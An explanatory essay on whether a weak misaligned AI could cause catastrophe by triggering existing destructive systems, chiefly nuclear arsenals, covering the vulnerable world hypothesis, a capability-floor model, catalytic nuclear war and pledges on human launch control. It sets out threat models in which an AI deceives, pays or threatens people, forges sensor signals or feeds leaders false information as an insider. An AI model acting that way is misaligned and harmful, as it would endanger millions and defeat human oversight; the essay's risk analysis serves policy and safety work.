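# Could a weak misaligned AI cause a catastrophe with destructive power that already exists?

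## What is the argument that a weak AI could use destructive power already in place?

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Such a system might do terrible damage with fairly modest ability, because the world already contains nuclear arsenals, stocks of dangerous pathogens, power grids that can collapse, payment systems on which whole economies depend, and chemical plants and dams that store a lot of energy. The AI would only need to set off a disaster by using or disrupting one of them. Researchers have long worried that a misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe, but in most of their scenarios it outthinks every human institution and takes control with new weapons it has invented.

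A *destructive lever* is an existing system or stockpile that takes little effort to set off compared with the harm it can do. A *weak AI system* falls well short of general superhuman ability and could not build its own means of mass destruction, though it may still prove theorems or write software better than most people. The *capability floor* is the lowest level of ability at which an AI system could cause a catastrophe. The argument is that because destructive levers already exist, this floor is lower than the usual scenarios suggest.

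The argument appeals partly because it is concrete. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) complain that AI safety researchers describe loss of control in vague and a priori terms, and they point to existing critical infrastructure instead. They worry about autonomous cyber-weapons that militaries build on purpose, which is a different route to harm but involves some of the same existing systems.

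The argument has four premises:

1. Large destructive capacity already exists.
2. Setting that capacity off takes less ability than building it.
3. Some AI systems will be misaligned and will also have access to a lever, either directly or through people and machines that do.
4. The barriers around the levers will sometimes fail.

If all of them hold, a weak AI system could cause a catastrophe.

Few people dispute that the destructive capacity exists. Using it plausibly takes less ability than building it in many cases, but not always. A state can guard a stockpile so heavily that getting through the safeguards would be harder than building a new one, so the comparison has to be made case by case. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) says that limited ability has so far been the main constraint on military AI, and expects trust to become the constraint as systems improve. CNAS also distinguishes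 misalignment from sabotage by an adversary, since misalignment can arise in training without an attacker.

The claim that barriers sometimes fail sounds like the argument's safest premise, and it is the one the argument depends on most. A failure matters only if it happens where a misaligned system has access, when the system has some reason to act, and before anybody steps in. A large number of attempts makes this more likely. If, to use invented figures, a barrier stopped all but one attempt in ten thousand, and AI systems made a thousand independent attempts a year, the chance of at least one success over ten years would be 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent. The attempts are unlikely to be independent, however, because operators who notice the first hundred will usually change the barrier.

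### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The most similar argument in philosophy is the vulnerable world hypothesis. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia-style entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* treats Bertrand Russell's 1945 speech to the House of Lords as a precursor. Russell asked whether a scientific society could continue to exist or must destroy itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the hypothesis more carefully.

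In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, and Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than care.

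Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A ban on physics research would have led clever students to guess the reason. Governments could never have collected all the glass and metal. Bostrom thinks hundreds of people would eventually each have destroyed a city, some from hatred or delusion, some for ransom, and some just to see what would happen.

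Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make civilisation's devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This condition has three features. States cannot watch and intercept closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing things that almost everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. And motives vary so widely that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too.

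He sorts vulnerabilities into four types:

- **Type 1:** a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Easy nukes belong here.
- **Type 2a:** powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which whichever side struck first would have survived more or less unharmed.
- **Type 2b:** a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation, as it would if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide.
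- **Type 0:** a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who mean no harm set off the disaster. Before the first nuclear test, scientists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, they calculated a yield of six megatons and got fifteen.

Within Type 1, the more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one crude nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced something that could kill billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation would fall within a few years, because one success anywhere would be enough.

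"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people), or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP lasting more than a decade. "Catastrophe" will mean the same thing from here on. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) sets a much lower threshold of one million deaths, across several regions of the world and within a few years at most.

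Whether an event counts as a catastrophe depends heavily on the threshold. A burst dam or a month without card payments would be a disaster, perhaps a historic one, but would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold. Extinction, the outcome in RAND's study of AI scenarios, is far beyond it. Most attacks using infrastructure could reach Bostrom's threshold only by causing a lasting loss of economic output.

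### Doubts about the hypothesis

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it is unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts a popular claim often made alongside Nick Bostrom's hypothesis of that name, that technology is letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage. Hanson has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend, whether for guns, germs, hacking or financial crashes. He cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who held in 2012 that one person alone can't kill more people today than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also cites Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg, who plotted a historical index of weapon lethality and found that it rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons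 need large support teams.

Bostrom considers the lack of a trend in lethality per dollar weak evidence, since a black ball would appear as a sudden break from the trend so far. A reader of Hanson's post made a point that matters more for AI, which is that thieves do not pay to build what they steal. Lethality per dollar includes the cost of building a weapon, but if the weapon already exists, someone else has paid that cost. Sandberg's point about support teams still holds, because a weak AI would have to fool or get around the crews, officers and technicians who operate an arsenal.

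Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". He thinks extreme and unlikely scenarios are poor guides to policy, because for every one that favours more government, somebody can imagine another that favours less. Bostrom's remedies are strong global governance and very effective preventive policing, which he illustrates with constant surveillance of everyone. He says almost nothing about their downsides because he thinks readers already know them, but Hanson wants people to look for downsides that nobody has noticed. The best defence of Bostrom comes from a commenter on the online essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, who says that Bostrom makes the strength of the case for surveillance roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. This answers the logical objection but mostly doesn't answer Hanson's practical one, because nobody knows the probability.

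*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), takes the hypothesis seriously but finds it awkward. Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make its end near-inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as they are. No ordinary experiment can decide between the two. The vulnerable world hypothesis covers all possible future technologies, far more than anyone could explore, and even a cheap doomsday device would prove only that ruin was possible. Nielsen also questions the definition, because "governance" and "diverse motivations" might mean little for beings very unlike humans.

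He answers his own doubt about testing by saying that people can still judge an untestable claim more or less plausible. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. Before anyone understood the mechanism, there was no reason to expect that it would. The fact that nothing of the kind has happened by accident is not much comfort either, because chance tries very few of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas someone who understands the mechanism knows where to look. Similarly, a long run without an accidental disaster involving levers is only limited evidence about what a deliberate search for one would find.

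### From black balls to existing levers

The AI argument avoids most of Nielsen's problem with testing, because the destructive systems it relies on already exist and people can inspect them. But most of these systems are protected. Easy nukes are frightening because the ingredients are everywhere, whereas real nuclear weapons belong to nine states, and Bostrom counts them as a grey ball. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that leaders keep nuclear decisions for themselves; in China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch. States can also cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks, which would probably hamper even a superintelligent attacker, according to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*.

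The actors also differ from those in Bostrom's Type 1, where a new technology reaches a large population in which a few people want ruin. In the AI version, the destructive technology stays the same but the population changes, as developers add large numbers of agents whose motives need not follow the human pattern. Bostrom discusses a similar case, a period when only a small, definable group can use a dangerous technology, and he thinks screening that group could provide more time. For AI, screening would mean testing systems for misalignment before giving them access.

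The remedies are therefore milder. Guarding known sites takes much less work than watching everyone on earth. Bostrom sees little use in restricting materials that are already everywhere, but he calls restriction a great way to reduce some grey-ball threats.

The AI version of the argument developed piecemeal. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022), lists mechanisms by which a misaligned AI might gain power over people. One is "destructive capacity", which includes biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, as well as attacks on background conditions of survival such as food, water and energy. Other items on the list concern how an AI could gain access to destructive power. Automated infrastructure is easier for an AI to control than infrastructure that people must operate. Success at hacking depends on the hacker's skill relative to the defences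 of the time. Where an AI needs human labour, it may be able to get it by paying, persuading, deceiving or threatening people.

Carlsmith, however, is writing about strong systems, strategically aware planners that beat the best humans at some important tasks, and he gives reasons to doubt that weaker ones would get far. Weaker systems are easier to correct and more likely to misbehave where people will catch them, so he expects "warning shots", early attempts at deception or escape that humans notice and stop. He adds that a misaligned system may not be willing to use every means available to it. For example, developers might train out the tendency to harm people directly but miss subtler faults.

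A defender of the lever argument can reply that correction works well on an AI that has to gather money, computers and allies over months, but some levers do all their damage at once. Switching the AI off afterwards undoes none of it. This reply is much stronger for a missile launch than for a slow breakdown that operators can interrupt.

Matthijs Maas named the nuclear part of the idea in *Advanced AI governance* (2023), a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI that lists nuclear arsenals as an "overhang" for advanced AI systems. An *arsenal overhang* is existing military force, above all nuclear force, that a misaligned AI could take over or trigger. Maas lists it among catastrophes from intermediate AI systems, those short of general intelligence. The only source he cites for it is a 2022 post on nuclear risk by Michael Aird, who drew on Carlsmith's item on destructive capacity.

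Little has been published on this argument, but it matters for nuclear policy. If the danger is an AI that sets off weapons against their owners' wishes, making leaders more reluctant to fight does almost nothing to reduce it. Smaller forces, or forces arranged so that nobody can fire many weapons at once, might help.

Maas and colleagues also provide some evidence that older means of mass destruction are more practical than new ones. They conclude that production limits and costs prevent swarms of autonomous weapons from competing with the systems for mass destruction that states already have.

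### The floor as a minimum

An AI bent on destruction needs only the easiest route, and that gives the capability floor a simple form. Let B be the ability an AI would need to build new means of destruction. Let T1 to Tn be the abilities it would need to trigger each of n existing levers, counting only levers that could cause a catastrophe. The floor F is then

F = min(B, T1, ..., Tn)

The weak-AI argument amounts to the claim that at least one T is smaller than B. With invented numbers on a scale of 0 to 100:

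| Situation | B | T1 | T2 | T3 | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 | 70 | 55 | 60 | 55 |
| Harden the second lever to 80 | 90 | 70 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Harden the first lever to 85 instead | 90 | 85 | 55 | 60 | 55 |
| Harden the second and third levers to 80 | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 70 |

Initially, an AI with an ability of 58 could trigger the second lever even though it could not build anything catastrophic. Hardening that lever by 25 points raises the floor by only 5, because the third lever becomes the easiest route. Hardening only the first lever does not raise the floor at all. Adding a new lever either lowers the floor or leaves it unchanged.

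The formula is crude, partly because ability is not a single quantity. Carlsmith calls the level of AI capability "highly multidimensional". Suppose one lever requires 70 in hacking and 20 in persuasion, and another requires 10 in hacking and 60 in persuasion. A system with 60 in hacking and 50 in persuasion can use neither, although its average of 55 exceeds the average requirement of both levers (45 and 35). With several dimensions, the floor is a set of minimum profiles rather than a single number, and a system's overall score may be a poor guide to whether it meets any of them. Each T is also less sharp than a number suggests. Real barriers fail partly by chance, so whether a system is above or below the floor does not fully determine whether it succeeds.

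Access can also take the place of skill. A T of 55 might apply to an outsider that has to break into a control system and work out how to misuse it. If the operator has already given an AI the controls, T for the same lever might be only 20, and F drops from 55 to 20 even though no AI has improved. Requiring a person to approve each action raises T again, provided the person really checks. Nielsen similarly argues that the danger of catastrophic technologies in general depends on everything around them. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade. The floor can therefore shift with defences and permissions as well as with the ability of AI systems.

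## Could an outsider start a nuclear war between two nuclear powers?

Nuclear arsenals are the most obvious existing means of causing a catastrophe. An outsider, such as a terrorist group, a third state or a misaligned AI, might provoke two nuclear powers into attacking each other without having to steal or launch a weapon itself. Strategists have worried about this since the early Cold War, though many doubted it would work.

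### How much harm the arsenals could do

The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bomber bases. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian.

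The Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces* gives the count by state. Kristensen and Korda also lead that work, so it is not an independent check. Most governments publish almost nothing that would allow one.

| State | Military stockpile | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
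| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |

The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the countries it targeted, as Maas and colleagues recount. Daniel Ellsberg, a former war planner, later recalled projections of up to 600 million deaths worldwide.

Recent estimates are higher because they include famine. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of extinction risks, cites an estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, and the soot would block sunlight for years. In the largest scenario, 4,400 weapons kill 360 million people directly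 and raise 150 million tonnes of soot. Calorie production from the main crops then falls by about 90 per cent within three or four years. In the India–Pakistan scenarios, 100 to 500 weapons kill 27 million to 164 million people directly and raise 5 million to 47 million tonnes of soot. The modellers assumed that countries would stop trading food.

Direct deaths therefore fall well short of Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion, even in the largest war. A war between the United States and Russia might still meet his economic criterion. A war between India and Pakistan would probably count as a catastrophe only if famine followed, and that depends on the amount of soot. In the model, blast and hunger together kill just under 1 billion people with 16 million tonnes of soot and about 1.5 billion with 27 million tonnes.

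Scientists disagree about how much soot would rise. The same review notes that a team led by Reisner predicts less soot and milder effects. Congress asked for an independent assessment, and the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found large uncertainties at almost every step, including how much fuel a modern city contains, when separate fires would merge into a firestorm, how high the smoke would climb and how much of it rain would remove. Smoke from wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 reached the stratosphere, which supports the basic mechanism. But that smoke contained at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war scenario.

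Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that university and civilian government scientists mostly predict severe cooling after a nuclear war, while scientists at the American weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in a usable arsenal affects their judgement, though he accepts that some of their criticisms are fair. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

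The figure of 5 billion looks more like a bad case than a central estimate. It is based on more weapons than all nuclear states now deploy. The National Academies use 2,000 warheads for a large war and think states are more likely to fire about half an arsenal than all of it. But using fewer weapons would not reduce the famine proportionally. In the model, 47 million tonnes of soot is already enough to leave 2.5 billion people without food.

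### Catalytic war

A *catalytic nuclear war* is a nuclear war between two states that a third party provokes. Anna Péczeli traces the history of the idea in a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory paper on how non-state groups affect nuclear escalation and deterrence. Around 1960, analysts feared that a small or new nuclear power might drag the United States and the Soviet Union into war, which they called the "Nth country" problem. In 1962, Donald Kobe set out a theory of catalytic war in which one superpower blames the other for something a third party did, leading to a chain of attack and counterattack. From the mid-1970s, the worry extended to terrorists.

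Strategists also use "catalytic" to describe a small nuclear state's attempt to draw a powerful patron into its defence. The usual example is South Africa's strategy under apartheid. Such a state wants its patron to know about the bomb and to step in before anyone uses it, whereas Kobe's third party wants a war and has to stay hidden.

Many scholars doubted that anyone would try Kobe's version. A plotter who was discovered could expect terrible retaliation from the superpowers, and better early warning and direct lines between Washington and Moscow made success unlikely. Péczeli notes that the fear of retaliation restrains states more than it restrains groups that prefer chaos or do not care whether they survive. American intelligence agencies once thought terrorists would avoid nuclear weapons for fear of losing public sympathy, and they mostly held this view until Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda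 appeared in the 1990s. A misaligned AI might also be hard to deter because it has no cities to threaten, although it could have other reasons not to want a nuclear war. Early warning and direct lines work the same way whoever the plotter is.

### What an outsider would need

A plot of this kind needs six things to happen in order:

1. Two nuclear powers are already in a crisis.
2. Something happens that looks like an attack or preparations for one.
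3. One side blames the other for it.
4. The leader who can order a nuclear strike believes this.
5. That leader uses nuclear weapons instead of waiting or responding in some other way.
6. The other side replies in kind, and the exchange grows.

Outside a crisis, officials are likely to treat a strange signal as a fault. An outsider might struggle to create a serious crisis but could wait for one. India and Pakistan, for example, have had several.

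A missile attack is hard to fake because states watch for missiles in several independent ways. The policy researchers Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the American system for nuclear command, control and communications has more than 150 parts. These parts include satellites that detect the heat of a launch, ground radars and detectors for nuclear explosions. A forged signal in one of them should conflict with the others, so an outsider would have to forge consistent signals in several at once.

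A bomb in a vehicle or an attack on a computer network is harder to attribute than a missile because it has no visible launch point. The outsider only needs its story to be believed until someone acts. Investigators can study the debris of a nuclear explosion to find out where the material came from, and Péczeli recommends improving this ability, but it takes time that leaders may think they lack. Cyberattacks are also hard to attribute quickly, and Maas and colleagues warn that a state could misread one and escalate.

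A hotline lets a leader ask the other side directly whether it attacked. A denial alone proves little, since a guilty government would also deny the attack, but the accused state can share evidence and show that its forces are not preparing to fight. Many newer nuclear rivalries lack such arrangements, according to Péczeli.

The best protection at the fourth and fifth steps is probably the ability to retaliate later. Submarines are extremely hard to find, and a single survivor could do unacceptable damage, so a leader who doubts a warning can wait. British submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union's "Perimeter" system was a more dangerous solution to the same problem. Once switched on in a crisis, it would launch the arsenal semi-automatically if it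 detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the Kremlin. This reduced the pressure on leaders to fire early, but it left fewer people to notice a mistake.

An outsider might instead try to launch the weapons itself. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that American nuclear weapons are not on a network, so nobody can hack them directly, though an advanced AI might be able to attack the systems that transmit launch orders. Lalwani and Winter-Levy add that intruders cannot test their software on the real command network without risking discovery. They would have to practise on a replica of a system whose details are secret.

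Nobody knows how well the sixth step would hold, because no two nuclear powers have ever fired nuclear weapons at each other.

The severity of the crisis matters more than its place as one of six steps suggests, because a worse crisis can make the other five more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crisis has begun and each of the other five steps has a one in five chance of following from the one before. The plot then works about once in 3,000 attempts. If a worse crisis raises each chance to one in two, the plot works about once in 32 attempts, roughly a hundred times as often.

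### Launch on warning and shared command networks

Under a *launch-on-warning* posture, a state is ready to fire its land-based missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the incoming missiles can destroy them. Missiles take less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and the leader has only part of that time to decide. Launching on warning means not waiting for an explosion, which would be the surest way to expose a false alarm. It also undoes some of the benefit of submarines, which let a leader retaliate safely later, because the leader may still feel pressure to fire the land-based missiles before they are destroyed.

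This posture requires weapons that are ready to fire, and most nuclear states keep few or none on high alert. Pakistan appears to store its warheads separately from its missiles, and India does the same with nearly all of its warheads. Getting them ready takes time, during which somebody might discover a forgery. But missile flight times between neighbours are very short, so leaders in a crisis might order warheads out of storage early. China is moving towards higher readiness. It is developing an early-warning system, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that it may have deployed up to 34 warheads.

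A different problem is that many states use the same satellites, communications and missiles for nuclear and conventional war, which the nuclear scholar James Acton calls *entanglement*. Russia's Iskander system fires missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, gives the example of American early-warning satellites, which detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. If such a satellite fails during a conventional war, its owner may conclude that the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike, even if the enemy wanted only to weaken its conventional defences.

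An outsider could exploit the same confusion, or cause it without meaning to, by damaging a network that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. Unlike a forged missile attack, the damage would be real, so checking the sensors would confirm it, and the victim would already have an enemy to blame. Not every nuclear power's systems are entangled in this way. Britain's nuclear command system supports no conventional operations, so damage to it would be less ambiguous.

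Separating the networks does not remove every danger. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* describes how the risk also depends on a network's shape. A network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but an attacker can be more confident of disabling it. If it is also separate from conventional forces, the attacker knows exactly what it is hitting, which makes a deliberate first strike more tempting. A network with many small hubs and several routes between them is harder to disable, but if it also carries conventional traffic, its complexity makes accidents more likely. Separate networks with many routes are the most resilient, but also the least efficient and the most expensive. The paper treats attacks that exploit trust in data as the most worrying, because they affect what leaders believe.

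The same paper also describes strong evidence on the other side. Researchers who studied large sets of cyberattacks, cyber operations during wars, war games and survey experiments found little sign that cyber operations make crises more violent. One suggested reason is that an attack on a computer angers people less than a bomb does. This is good evidence that leaders usually react calmly to cyberattacks, but very little of it comes from attacks on nuclear command during a war, where entanglement would matter most.

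### What AI changes

James Johnson revived the theory in a 2021 article on catalytic nuclear war in the age of AI. Péczeli describes four trends that he thinks make such a war more likely. First, armed forces are using AI throughout their nuclear operations, so an outsider can affect decisions by corrupting information, without access to a weapon. Second, states are automating more of their command systems, which gives intruders more to interfere with. Third, forged audio and video are convincing and cheap to make, and there may be no time to check them during a crisis. Fourth, more pairs of states now threaten each other with nuclear weapons, often without clear thresholds or any agreed way to calm a crisis.

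Even with these trends, Péczeli thinks that breaking into a command system and launching a weapon remains very difficult. She finds it more plausible that an outsider would use false information to worsen an existing crisis. People's tendency to accept reports that fit what they already believe, and to trust automated tools too much, could help the outsider.

Maas and colleagues use Johnson's distinctions between kinds of escalation. A state may escalate on purpose, or it may do so because of false information, a third party's interference with its command system, or an accident involving people and machines. They then describe six ways in which AI could make nuclear escalation more likely:

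- States could let AI authorise launches or choose targets.
- AI could speed up conflict and leave people less time to decide.
- AI could fail in systems around nuclear command, such as power grids or intelligence databases.
- AI-made disinformation could distort what leaders know.
- AI could help someone carry out cyberattacks on nuclear command.
- Better AI surveillance could make a state fear for its hidden weapons, and so tempt it or its rival to strike early.

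Disinformation and cyberattacks are the only items here that an outsider could make much use of. The others are risks that states create for themselves, and most would exist even if every AI system worked as its developers intended. They still matter for catalytic war, because leaders are easier to provoke when they have less time to decide or less confidence that their weapons will stay hidden. A misaligned AI that already ran one of the systems around nuclear command would be an insider, and could supply false information through a channel that officers trusted.

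AI seems to play a modest role in nuclear forces today. These systems are very secret, but Kristensen and Korda report a general assumption that AI mainly does supporting work, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring. Humans are still thought to hold launch authority and give the advice during a crisis, and several governments have promised that humans will keep making launch decisions.

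### Why it has never happened

No outsider has started a nuclear war. Cold War forces had many false alarms and accidents, but none led to a nuclear strike. Forged signals have caused alarm, as a hoax call to Pakistan's president did in 2008, but none has led to nuclear use.

Leaders have good reason to distrust an ambiguous warning, because acting on a false one would probably provoke the attack they feared. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that she doubts an American president would simply trust an AI system that reported locating every Chinese nuclear weapon. Her example concerns a planned first strike, but a president would have similar reasons to question a single alarming report. Leaders are probably less cautious when their state has few weapons and they fear losing them all at once. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law allows a pre-emptive strike if the country's leaders judge that a fatal attack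 on important strategic targets is coming.

The historical record is reassuring but limited. It covers about eighty years and only a few nuclear rivalries, and nobody knows how many serious attempts it includes. If there were almost none, the record mostly shows that people did not try. Those who might have tried also could not mass-produce convincing forgeries at almost no cost.

Distrust can also help the outsider. Leaders who know that anyone can fake a voice or a video may dismiss a false threat, but they may also dismiss a genuine reassurance from the other side. A forger could therefore make a crisis worse without persuading anyone that an attack had begun. A weak AI might well be able to do this, but war would still require two governments that were already close to fighting.

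## What have governments promised about human control of nuclear launch?

Four nuclear powers, the United States, Britain, France and China, have promised that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Most of these promises are political statements, and none is a treaty. If these governments keep their word, no AI will have the authority to fire their weapons. The promises protect much less against an AI that supplies the warnings and advice a leader acts on.

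### The promises so far

| When | Who | Wording | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint working paper, not binding |
| November 2024 | United States, China | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Affirmation by the two leaders, not binding |
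| December 2024 | United States Congress | AI should not weaken the rule that carrying out a president's nuclear decision takes positive human action | Statement of policy in the annual defence act |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems | Resolution, not binding |
| November 2026 | United States, China | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes | An American official's account of a conversation |

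The 2022 promise is the broadest that nuclear states have made. It covers actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out, so it extends to at least some early warning and intelligence work. But the three governments were not thinking specifically of AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that their paper never mentions it. American officials later put almost the same sentence into a draft declaration on military AI, but published the declaration without that sentence or any other reference to nuclear weapons.

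Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's 2024 statement addressed AI, but it covered only the decision to launch. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the statement was not a formal agreement. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) still calls it helpful, because it eased fears that major nuclear powers might automate launches. The American statute has more legal force than their statement, but it sets no penalty and binds only the United States.

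*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) was the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The Assembly demanded human control over the whole command system and urged nuclear powers to publish policies under which command systems would never "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Its disarmament committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) gives 118 to 9, also with 44 abstentions, which is probably the later vote in the full Assembly.

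Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear state abstained or opposed the resolution. The United States and Russia both voted against it. Klare quotes an American explanation for opposing a companion resolution on military AI in general, which was that it might lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. The same objection would apply to the nuclear resolution, which also treats human control as a stopgap until all nuclear weapons are gone. Nuclear states rarely welcome that goal in a resolution aimed at them.

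The United States had twice promised to keep humans in control when it voted against the resolution, so a vote against it is poor evidence that a government wants to automate its arsenal.

### What 2026 added

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, hold a review conference every five years. The 2026 conference ended without an agreed outcome document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, had expired that February.

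In July, Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued a non-binding appeal from Rome asking governments to avoid the reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, took up the appeal in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) and urged Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to start talks on the subject when they met in September.

China's list of what it and the United States agreed at the September summit contains no promise about nuclear launch. The list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026), includes a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that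 the leaders finished without a formal AI agreement.

Still, the incident channel may be more useful than another launch pledge in a crisis caused by a misaligned AI. Shortly before the summit, American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). Through a working channel, the accused government could explain that an AI had acted without orders, though this alone would prove no more than a denial over a hotline.

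Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). This covers far more decisions than the Biden–Xi statement but calls for less human control over each one, since a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

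Vladimir Putin joined Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in a declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full. The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and should not be fought, and they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI or set a date. According to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026), Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply.

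### Russia and China

Russia is the most important state that has not made a comparable promise. When the General Assembly took note of existing promises in 2025, it named the Chinese–American and British–French ones and urged other states to follow, but it had no similar Russian promise to cite.

Russia also inherited the Soviet Union's semi-automatic Perimeter system. Former Soviet officers have said that it left the final launch decision to a small crew in a protected bunker. Russian commanders have said that Perimeter is still in service. It is not publicly known how much of it is automatic today or whether it uses any AI.

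China has accepted the principle of human control and now has a forum to discuss it, but it has been much less willing to discuss the weapons themselves. Renshaw and Hunnicutt report that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones. This resistance makes it harder to turn the principle into rules for particular systems.

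### What the promises leave open

Governments have promised what is usually called a *human in the loop*, which means that a person must approve an action before a machine carries it out. Kimball considers the principle necessary but insufficient, because there are no agreed definitions and no way to hold anyone to account. If an AI identified an attack and recommended three responses in ranked order, and a president with four minutes left picked the first, the government could truthfully say that a human made the decision. But whether a human controlled the decision depends on what the president could have checked or rejected in those four minutes, and none of the promises sets a standard for that.

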